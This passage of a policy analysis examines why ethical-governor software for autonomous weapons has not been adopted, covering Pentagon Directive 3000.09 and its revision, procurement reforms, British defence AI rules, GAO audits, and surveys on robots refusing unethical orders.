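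The requirement closest to a built-in limit is that a weapon must finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. A drone sent to search a valley for an hour, for example, would have to stop or ask its operator when the hour was up or when it reached the ridge. It could comply using only a clock and a map boundary, without software that can distinguish a truck carrying ammunition from one carrying refugees.

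Senior reviewers must also verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it together account for risks to anything that isn't a target. A governor could help a weapon pass this review, but so could an order to use it only over open sea, which costs nothing to develop.

The directive can also make a late addition expensive. After a weapon's first operational tests, changes need further testing, and a change to the way it moves between operating states may mean testing the whole weapon again. A governor arguably makes such a change, because it adds a state in which the weapon has found its target but does not fire. If the new software changed the algorithms enough, senior reviewers who had already approved the weapon would have to approve it again. These are sensible precautions for software, but a manager can avoid the extra testing and review by leaving the module out.

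The directive requires the research under secretary and the chief digital and AI officer to turn the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into "concrete, testable requirements", but no public requirement calls for a module that can prevent a weapon from firing. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four of ten project officials told auditors in 2026 that their requirements weren't aligned with the responsible AI tenets.

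### What the directive exempts

The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that aren't weapons. It also excuses four classes of weapon from senior review, the approval by three officials that other autonomous weapons need:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
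- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, firing at objects and not at people
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at objects to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

These weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review. The exemptions for defensive weapons are fairly easy to justify, because a gun that shoots down missiles may have only seconds to fire and seldom has civilians in its sights.

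The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for ethical-control software, because a developer can qualify for it by having a human choose the targets in every mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Keeping that operator is an easier way through the Pentagon's approvals than building a governor, but the operator can't make that decision if an enemy jams the link.

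In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review altogether, though the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

Suppliers can't learn much from past reviews either. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through one, and a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Suppliers therefore can't find out whether reviewers have ever approved a weapon because of its onboard checks or rejected one for lacking them.

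### A rule under revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Three months after the deadline, no updated text was public and no news outlet had reported that the Pentagon had finished the update.

The Pentagon may have finished updating Directive 3000.09 privately. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the changes became public only after Bloomberg reporters saw the document. NDTV published their story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. By law the Pentagon must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, but that notice doesn't give suppliers the new text. The latest version they can read is from 2023.

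NSPM-11 could help or hurt a supplier of governors. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and tells agencies to prioritize research on those qualities, which might fund work on governors. But it also calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities" and for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it is meant to stop suppliers from keeping any power to disable the military's AI. An official could easily count a module that blocks an officer's order as one of those unnecessary barriers.

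The main worry in Congress is that the revision will weaken existing safeguards. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous revision for the Biden administration, was less concerned. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect weapons that work, but a reliable drone can still hit the wrong kind of target if its orders allow it.

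Yearly reviews are a reasonable way to keep up with AI, but they make a long investment riskier. Suppose a company could sell a module only while one clause of the directive stayed in force, and each review had an 80 per cent chance of leaving that clause alone. The chance that the clause survives n reviews would be 0.8 to the power n:

| Reviews | Chance that the clause survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
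| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 12 | 7% |

If the module cost $4 million to develop and would earn $7 million while the clause remained in force, the company would need at least a 57 per cent chance that the clause would survive to break even on average. It could wait through two reviews without expecting a loss, but not three. A major weapon programme takes roughly twelve years to deliver. These figures are invented, and the company's real position is worse because no clause creates the sale.

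The wait for a new directive can't explain much of the history, though. The existing directive had been in force for more than 13 years when Trump ordered the rewrite, and no sale of a governor is known from that time. The lack of a requirement better explains those years, and the rewrite is at most an extra reason for companies to hold back now.

Some evidence suggests that clear procedures encourage programmes. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". He was referring to autonomous weapons, but a clause listing which onboard checks would satisfy the reviewers might also encourage the adoption of ethical-control software.

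Officials have also misdescribed the existing rule. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", although officials often claim it does. A year later, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility for lawful use lies with people, "not within the software itself". A customer who believes a human approves every shot has little reason to pay for software that checks each one again.

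Some argue that designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The directive leaves open whether such checks would count towards appropriate human judgement. If they did, a governor would help a programme manager get a weapon approved, which is a far stronger selling point than ethics alone.

According to NDTV, the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply the guidelines, which anyone writing constraints for a governor would need.

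### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The revision has also started an argument over which systems the directive should cover. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands these weapons. Bondar and Mande would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or directs one from outside. The directive would then cover a program that picks targets for a thousand drones, even if the drones could not pick targets themselves.

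That change could make ethical control easier to buy. The Pentagon could put one check in the shared software instead of fitting a governor to every drone, and the check could use the latest no-strike list. It could not replace an onboard governor where the enemy jams the link.

Bondar and Mande are less clear about what their definition covers. They write that it would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". By that test, the directive would cover Maven, which suggests targets for people to approve, and perhaps a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Their formal definition would exclude both, because neither selects and engages targets without a human.

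Just Security's article proposes keeping the Pentagon's existing categories and clarifying the boundaries between them, especially the term "specific target group". Under the directive, a commander already can't select "all tanks of this model" and still call the drone semi-autonomous. But suppose a brigade sends a swarm after a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt them down one by one. If the new text limited how far and for how long the drones could pursue the tanks, an onboard check would be an obvious way to enforce those limits.

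Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Because a drone labelled semi-autonomous avoids senior review, suppliers have a reason to prefer that label. This also leaves them no reason to point out when a governor would be useful.

The two proposals overlap, because Just Security also wants the update to settle how the categories apply to AI that helps plan attacks. Some members of Congress agree. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Naval Postgraduate School's software checks orders during mission planning, so the bill could give a programme office a reason to consider it. The Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks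 with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS notes that it doesn't define that judgement.

### Buying what performs best

The Pentagon has asked for far more money for autonomous weapons while the rule has stayed unsettled. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a cross-service body that buys uncrewed systems, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it, or 240 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the growth, because the $225 million was a new office's first budget and Congress can cut the request. Still, the request is nearly three times what the whole Pentagon got for science and technology in fiscal 2025.

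One-thousandth of that request, $54 million, would pay for Arkin's original grant 180 times, or for CoVar's entire ASIMOV contract more than six times. The Pentagon could afford to develop and test a governor if it wanted one. Bondar and Mande report that Feinberg made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, which shows that the Pentagon can also give software a lasting place in the budget.

The Pentagon is also reorganising how it buys these systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that by July Hegseth had ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command.

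The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the command to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they planned to talk to Congress by the end of December 2026 about giving the command powers to buy equipment, much as a military service does. Support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass a law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

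The new command would buy weapons based on performance. In an October letter that MeriTalk reported on, West and Strasiser wrote that the Pentagon will buy a system in quantity or drop it depending on how it does in contests, exercises and combat. They want companies to work directly with military units, and they want regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems.

This could suit ethical-control software better than the old process did. A small company might get a governor into an exercise without waiting years for a formal requirement. Commanders could ask for governors on drones they expected to use in towns and omit them from drones meant for the open ocean. But the company would need a governor that worked on a real drone, and neither Arkin's group nor the Navy project is known to have got beyond simulation.

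### Whether restraint would be scored

A governor's chances in such a competition depend on what the judges score. The published accounts of Project Agincourt mention no measure of restraint. Vincent reports that West and Strasiser describe the command's mission in terms of speed, scale, cost and "persistent combat power". They may also intend to score lawful conduct, but a company deciding what to build can't assume that.

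A hypothetical exercise shows how much the scoring matters. Two drones search an area with 100 enemy vehicles and some civilian ones. The drone without a governor destroys more of the enemy but also hits more civilians:

| | Enemy vehicles destroyed | Civilian vehicles hit | Score with no penalty | Score with a 2-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without governor | 90 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| With governor | 84 | 1 | 84 | 82 |

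Hitting an enemy vehicle earns one point. If there is no penalty for hitting a civilian vehicle, the drone without a governor wins by six points. The drone with a governor wins if the penalty exceeds 1.5 points, so the judges would only have to treat a civilian vehicle as somewhat more important than an enemy one.

If the exercise has no civilian vehicles, the penalty makes no difference. The governor would lose points for every lawful attack it wrongly blocked and gain none for stopping unlawful ones. Putting realistic civilian vehicles on a range takes money and effort.

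Combat zones contain many civilians, but a drone that correctly leaves a bus alone produces no wreck to count, and a drone that hits one may be out of contact at the time. Units would quickly notice some failures of restraint, such as an attack on their own trucks, but would be slower to learn of an attack on a farmhouse behind enemy lines.

Under a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September 2026, buying or delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are also to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Project Agincourt could adopt the memo's definition of success. If it adopted only the pressure against delay, a module that slowed approval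 would start at a disadvantage.

### Britain's rules for defence AI

Britain has a broader binding policy. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence* (JSP 936), which sets rules for AI across defence, from office software to weapons. The American argument over whether targeting software is a weapon matters less in Britain, because JSP 936 applies to the software either way.

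Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each named a responsible AI senior officer. These officers submit yearly statements on how their organisations follow the policy, and must support the statements with evidence that can withstand an audit. Especially novel, risky or contentious uses of AI may need approval at a very senior level, including from ministers.

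The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' early statements. Several organisations have rewritten their internal policies, over half have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some have added the new rules to their existing checks. The ministry also thinks the policy has helped companies understand what it expects from them. The evidence for these changes is the ministry's own account of what its officers reported.

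The ministry acknowledges that the effort is at a "formative stage". Every statement listed a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. Staff are still working out how to turn the general policy into instructions for particular uses of AI, and writing a requirement for a governor involves the same difficulty. The senior officers don't test or certify individual systems, and the ministry gives no example of a weapon that JSP 936 changed or stopped.

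Britain's position on human control is also less settled than the policy suggests. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that in June 2026 defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. In December the defence minister Luke Pollard was still telling Parliament that weapons which select and attack targets must have human involvement, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that the ministry's statements on AI weapons were "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That criticism is too harsh on the duties JSP 936 sets for officials, but it is fair about what a drone's software must do.

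The British government plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, which calls for mandatory testing. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, says the first parts of a "digital targeting web", which will connect weapons and speed up decisions about targets, were due in 2026. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain would have as much trouble as Project Agincourt in crediting a weapon for restraint.

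Contracts may be the most promising way to get ethical-control software adopted in Britain. The organisations told the ministry that they urgently needed more consistent terms for buying AI, and the ministry is encouraging its senior officers to write responsible AI into contracts. If a drone contract required software that blocked attacks on a list of protected sites, the supplier would have to build it to get paid.

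## Feedback between researchers, programme offices and units

The programme office, the team that buys and manages a drone, can require ethical-control software in the contract only if someone there knows what the software can do. The software's developers also need to know what units want from it and how it would fail in use. Developers, programme offices and units seem to have shared little of this information about Arkin's ethical governor.

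### What happened to Arkin's project

Arkin brought up robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting on future research, when the military was investing heavily in robots. He told Communications of the ACM that "to my surprise, I wasn't laughed out of the room", though he called the project "a hard sell". He suggested that the size of the 2006 grant, $300,000 over three years, might reflect the Pentagon's enthusiasm for the subject.

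According to Arkin's final report, the money paid for three graduate students at half time, an undergraduate at a little over a third time, and 10 per cent of his own time. The team surveyed opinion on lethal robots in the first year, designed the software in the second, and built and tested it in the third. Besides the prototype, the project produced a journal article, six conference papers, five technical reports and a book.

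Arkin submitted the final report in September 2009. He later described what usually happens next: "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback." The Pentagon kept talking to him, which he thought might mean it wanted more research. Interest in more research would not have meant that the Pentagon wanted to buy the governor, and no public record shows that a programme office evaluated the software or gave a reason for not adopting it.

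The report's paperwork makes the silence less surprising. The cover sheet lists 611102, an Army budget code for basic research, the stage furthest from a purchase. The form has fields for papers, talks, inventions, degrees and the number of graduating students who intend to work for the Pentagon, but none for a military office that might use the result.

Arkin listed 26 talks about the work between April 2007 and October 2009, at least five of them to military audiences. He gave three of those five in September 2007, when the team was still designing the governor. They were at a workshop run by the defence secretary's office, another workshop at the Army's vehicle research centre in Detroit, and a meeting at the Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia. Only the other two came late enough for him to have had a prototype to show. One was for a study of armed ground robots by the Army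 Science Board, which advises the Army but doesn't buy weapons, and the other was at an Air Force symposium for academics.

Some of the right people knew about the governor, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the project's fate. None of them is on record as responsible for deciding what to do with it.

### What each side needs to know

A manager choosing drone software would want to know how much computing power it needs, which sensors it depends on, how often it blocks lawful attacks, and who will keep its rules up to date. Arkin's papers explain the governor's logic in detail but provide little of this information. A basic research grant didn't require him to provide it, and no programme office is known to have asked for it.

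Units could not report back on using a governor, because none is known to have had one. But they know a great deal about what a governor would depend on, including how often a drone's software confuses a bus with a truck, how out of date the no-strike list tends to be, and how long a crew will wait for a second opinion. Arkin's group had to invent the blast radii in its demonstration, and it never learned from a unit whether its override would be too slow to use.

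If a force fielded a governor, the kind of feedback it collected would matter as much as the amount. In the earlier hypothetical, a weapon proposes 1,000 shots, and the software stops 19 of the 20 unlawful ones but also wrongly stops 49 lawful ones. Crews would have good reason to complain about the 49 but little reason to report the 19, and the one unlawful shot that got through might come to light only if somebody investigated the deaths. Developers who heard only complaints would know of 49 failures and no successes, and would probably loosen the software's restrictions.

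A better method would be to log every decision, together with what the sensors saw, and have someone independent judge a sample. Even then, one unit might not fire often enough. In the same example, most refusals are correct only if the software wrongly stops fewer than about 1.9 per cent of lawful shots. Suppose a unit has seen no mistaken refusals at all and wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below that figure. The number of lawful shots it needs, n, must satisfy:

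(1 − 0.019)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The number needed is 157 lawful shots if there have been no mistakes, and more if there have been any. A unit that fires a particular drone ten times a year would take almost 16 years to reach 157, so units would have to pool their records.

The Pentagon's rules for testing weapons do little to encourage such feedback. In December 2025, GAO compared them with the practices of leading companies, which include collecting users' opinions throughout development. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the policies for software and for urgent purchases contained some of these practices, but the policies for the two kinds of programme that account for most weapons spending largely did not. According to Jamison's *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (2025), GAO wanted formal agreements with end users on how developers would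 gather their feedback.

The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, which concerned feedback. GAO had asked the Navy to require test plans that formalise continuing input from users. The Navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators when they define a weapon's tasks and how to measure them. That is a fair answer for the start of a programme, but a weaker one for software that changes after sailors begin to use it, because the problems they discover then did not exist when the programme defined the tasks.

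### Why information gets lost

The simplest cause is that researchers move on when a grant ends. Graduate students leave for other jobs, and the professor needs a new grant, which may be on another subject. If a programme office becomes interested three years later, it may find a published algorithm but nobody with time to adapt it. A small follow-on payment for answering questions and fixing the code would solve much of this problem, but a research office has little reason to offer one unless a customer is waiting.

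Usually no particular office has the job of receiving the work. *GAO's Artificial Intelligence (2022)* recommended that the Pentagon define who is responsible for what when its organisations collaborate on AI. The Pentagon agreed, and has since carried out the report's other six recommendations, but this one was still open in August 2026, when officials estimated that they would finish by April 2027. In 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that delays in issuing the AI office's founding documents had left the rest of the department unclear about that office's role. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what", as Military Times reported.

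If people inside the Pentagon can't tell which office handles a question about AI, a university laboratory has even less chance of finding it.

Secrecy blocks information in both directions. Suppose an officer turns down a governor because the drone's camera can't tell one vehicle from another at dusk. The officer can't explain this to a professor without a security clearance, because an enemy could exploit the weakness. The professor may then spend years improving the governor's logic when the problem is the camera. Secrecy also keeps tools away from people who could use them. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An Air Force respondent blamed commercial secrecy, because suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

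Armed forces have good reasons to classify a weapon's weaknesses, so more openness can't be the whole remedy. A go-between with security clearance could run the researchers' software on secret recordings and give the researchers only the scores and a general description of the failures.

Staff rotation probably makes this feedback worse. American officers typically change posts every two or three years, while a major weapon programme takes about 12 years to deliver. At three years each, four officers would hold the same job in that time, and the fourth may never have heard of a demonstration that impressed the first. Civilian staff stay longer and preserve some of this knowledge. Nobody has published a count of projects lost this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

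Armed forces also reorganise whole offices. The Pentagon ran its AI work through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from 2018, replaced it in 2022 with the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), and moved the CDAO to a different part of the organisation in August 2025. A researcher who had found the right contact in 2019 might have had to find a new one twice.

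Better feedback might not have got the governor onto a weapon. The Navy's project on mission orders had ready access to officers, and it also stopped at simulation. But a refusal with reasons is very useful to later researchers. If the Army had told Arkin that the override was too slow or that the drones couldn't supply the evidence his software needed, other researchers could have worked on those problems. Without an answer, they can't tell whether fixing the governor's faults would lead anyone to adopt it.

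### The Responsible AI tenets and the office behind them

Since 2020 the Pentagon has had a programme that could, in principle, carry some of this information. It adopted ethical principles for AI that February, and in May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued the memo that set out the six Responsible AI tenets:

- Governance: oversight and accountability, both across the Pentagon and within each of its organisations.
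- Warfighter trust: training and testing, with real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for managing risk from design through to use.
- Requirements validation: writing responsible AI into the formal requirements for AI systems.
- Ecosystem: cooperation with universities, companies and allies.
- Workforce: hiring, training and keeping people who understand the subject.

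Several of these tenets address the gaps that Arkin ran into. Developers would learn from users' feedback, cooperation with universities would give researchers a way to take part, and requirements validation would bring the results into purchases. But the tenets are not binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of them, in an NPR story carried by KJZZ.

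GAO published the report of that review, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. It describes how the Pentagon turned the tenets into 64 planned actions in 2022 and divided them among its organisations. The CDAO supplies guidance, and the other organisations carry out most of the actions. Within the CDAO, a Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through testing and monitoring, and for removing regulatory obstacles. The Pentagon has said throughout that it wants to speed up the adoption of AI, on the theory that people will use systems they trust.

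As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 actions were incomplete. Since 2023, the division had been allowed to fill ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and it had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to hire more people during the current restructuring.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from across the Pentagon are supposed to compare problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times, officials said the division had been too busy to organise meetings because it was writing guidance on generative AI and contributing to government-wide advice on AI risks. Both are reasonable work for such an office, so the lapse looks more like a shortage of people than a decision to drop the subject.

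Four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny describes two of these problems. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to get examples from others while setting up its own oversight.

GAO warned that the council could lapse again because it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. In 2026 the Department of Defense agreed to have the council adopt a charter, which it had already told the council to do in the 2022 plan.

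None of this can explain what happened to Arkin's governor in 2009, because neither the tenets nor the council existed then. It matters more for anyone who brings the Pentagon a similar module now. They would most likely take it to a branch of the CDAO whose officials told GAO that it plans to gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools. The officials did not describe the branch as having any power to make a weapon programme use those lessons.

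The move in August 2025 may have made that harder. The CDAO used to report to the deputy secretary, who outranks both the research and the purchasing sides of the Pentagon. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office can't order a service to buy anything. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) adds that the under secretary has little guarantee that the services' own research matches his priorities. The office for the tenets is now closer to the laboratories but no longer has direct access to someone who could settle a dispute with a weapon programme.

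Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, sees the move differently. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office work faster and concentrate on delivering what the department needs. Hegseth is impatient with bodies like the council. In a January 2026 speech, he called it unacceptable that the Pentagon runs on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

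He has a point about committees, since monthly meetings are a slow way to get a drone fixed. A weapon team that talks to its users every week could learn more than a council would, but only about its own weapon. Someone would still have to pass the lesson on to other teams making the same mistake, and the three people who do this for the entire department also have other work.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had come out only eight days earlier, so this is little evidence of its intentions.

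### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all of them were weapons. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

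| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has your office identified risks in using it in operations? | Six said yes, four said no |

All ten had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

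The four projects without matching requirements are the most relevant to ethical-control software, but they don't show that anyone built something irresponsible. Engineers can follow the tenets even if the requirements don't include them. As Czyz pointed out, some of the projects were also at an early stage, so their managers may add requirements later, though late changes can be expensive.

It is worrying that three officials didn't know about monitoring, because developers can't learn from a system's use if nobody records what it does. The answers on risk are easier to misread, because the six offices that had found risks were doing what the tenets encourage. The four that had found none may deserve more attention.

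The sample is too small to support a general claim. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO asked about fewer than 3 per cent of them. It warned that the results can't be generalised to the other projects. Even if it had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO also ran the survey from 12 June to 14 August 2025, at the end of the council's long gap, which may have made things look worse than usual.

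Still, six of the ten told GAO that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets. All six had AI projects to run, and the council was meant to provide the sort of contact they were asking for.

### Lessons from 13 AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, an earlier audit published in April 2026, examined what government buyers learn from one another. It covers 13 purchases: four at the Pentagon, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. Findings from this sample can't be generalised to all federal purchases either.

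None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI. Officials said they didn't because their policies didn't require it, and GAO confirmed this by checking the policies. Officials at all four agencies also said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

Two civilian cases show how lessons are lost when nobody records them. Veterans Affairs tried software that searched patients' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, and dropped it in January 2023 because it didn't improve enough on existing methods to justify the cost. Nobody wrote down the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. At the federal disaster agency, staff found that a program for assessing damage from aerial pictures had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions it hadn't been trained on. They told the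 supplier but kept no record for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract. The agency has since retired the program.

A weapon programme could easily repeat the second mistake. Suppose one unit learns that a governor trained on European villages fails to recognise homes in the Gulf. If it tells only the supplier, a unit in another command may deploy the same version the next month.

Some of the Pentagon's lessons would be useful to anyone buying a governor. Maven began without well-defined requirements because officials wanted it quickly. They then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries, and wrote performance measures into later contracts. The Maven team also gave several companies small contracts to try out their software before buying more, which would be a cheap way to compare governors. The Army's experience with prices would be useful to a company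 planning to license a governor by the vehicle. For the targeting software on its new XM-30 combat vehicle, the Army turned down proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year.

Maven is also evidence that feedback can work inside the Pentagon. Its team holds weekly planning meetings and delivers improvements to users in 90-day cycles. But Maven had money, users and a team whose job was to keep improving it, while Arkin's governor had none of these once the grant ended.

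GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons and submit them to a shared online collection run by the General Services Administration, and the Pentagon agreed. The collection should help with contract terms and prices, but a civilian agency's website is not a suitable place to explain why a particular weapon's software failed to recognise a school. The Pentagon would need its own classified collection for that, open to cleared researchers as well as buyers.

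## Attitudes in the forces to a weapon that can refuse

Better feedback would do little for ethical-control software if officers didn't want it in the first place. An officer might turn down a drone with a governor for any of four reasons:

- Indifference: the officer has never thought about the subject, and nobody has asked them to.
- Distrust: the officer doubts that the software can tell a farmer from a rifleman.
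- Objection to being blocked: the officer believes the software works but won't accept a machine that can stop a lawful order.
- Restraint as a cost: the officer thinks that holding fire gets soldiers killed or gives the enemy time.

A convincing field trial would reassure officers who distrust the governor, but those who object to being blocked might like it even less after watching it block shots reliably. Indifference is the hardest of the four attitudes to measure, because people with no interest in a subject rarely answer surveys about it.

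### The survey in Arkin's project

The Army's grant to Arkin paid for a survey as well as the governor. Moshkina and Arkin report the results in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007). They recruited people online, through robotics newsletters and conferences, magazines such as *The Economist* and *Military History Magazine*, discussion groups, and handouts to Army cadets at Georgia Tech. They also emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied. When the survey closed in October 2007, they had 517 responses, 430 of them complete enough to use.

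The questions compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. Respondents said in which roles and kinds of war they would accept each one, what ethical standards robots should meet, and whether a robot may refuse an unethical order. They also said who is to blame for lethal mistakes, what the benefits and risks are, whether robots make wars easier to start, and whether emotions such as guilt would improve a military robot.

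| | Military | Roboticists | Policymakers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents with this background | 127 | 234 | 69 | 116 |
| Agree that a robot may refuse an unethical order | 60% | 56% | 49% | 66% |
| Disagree | 27% | 26% | 36% | 22% |
| Want higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers | 58% | 67% | 62% | 70% |
| Accept autonomous robots, averaged over six roles | 55% | 53% | 62% | 43% |
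| Accept autonomous robots taking human life, averaged over kinds of war | 44% | 31% | 45% | 25% |
| See the risk to civilians as a significant concern | 58% | 69% | 74% | 67% |
| Blame senior commanders for an autonomous robot's lethal mistake | 71% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Blame the robot's designer | 72% | 71% | 70% | 75% |
| Think guilt would benefit a military robot | 40% | 49% | 42% | 54% |

Respondents with military experience were much more willing than the public to let autonomous robots kill, and less worried about civilians than any other group. But they were no more opposed than the roboticists to a robot refusing an unethical order, and 35 per cent of them strongly agreed that a robot may do so. Policymakers were the group most reluctant to allow such refusals.

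These differences over refusal are too small to rely on. Even with a random sample, a figure based on 127 people could easily be off by eight or nine points, and this sample was far from random. Moshkina and Arkin warn that respondents selected themselves, and they ran statistical tests only on the roboticists. The groups also overlap. According to the report, 27 per cent of the roboticists had a military background, which is about 63 people, or half of the military group. Anyone with military experience counted as military, so that group could include cadets and people who had left the forces long before.

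The survey's wording limits its findings more than its sampling does. It asked about an *unethical* order, so respondents could assume that the robot was right to refuse. A colonel could support refusal in that case and still reject a governor that sometimes blocks lawful attacks. The survey is therefore decent evidence that soldiers aren't repelled by the idea of a machine refusing an order, but it doesn't show how many mistaken refusals they would tolerate.

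In his final report to the Army, Arkin added that Americans and people with more experience of firearms were less willing than other respondents to let a robot refuse. Both findings suggest that a survey of serving American troops might have produced a figure below 60 per cent.

### Newer surveys of officers and soldiers

Later researchers have mostly studied trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the forces draw their future generals and admirals. In October 2023 each officer read nine short descriptions of a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied at random between descriptions, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature changed the officers' trust.

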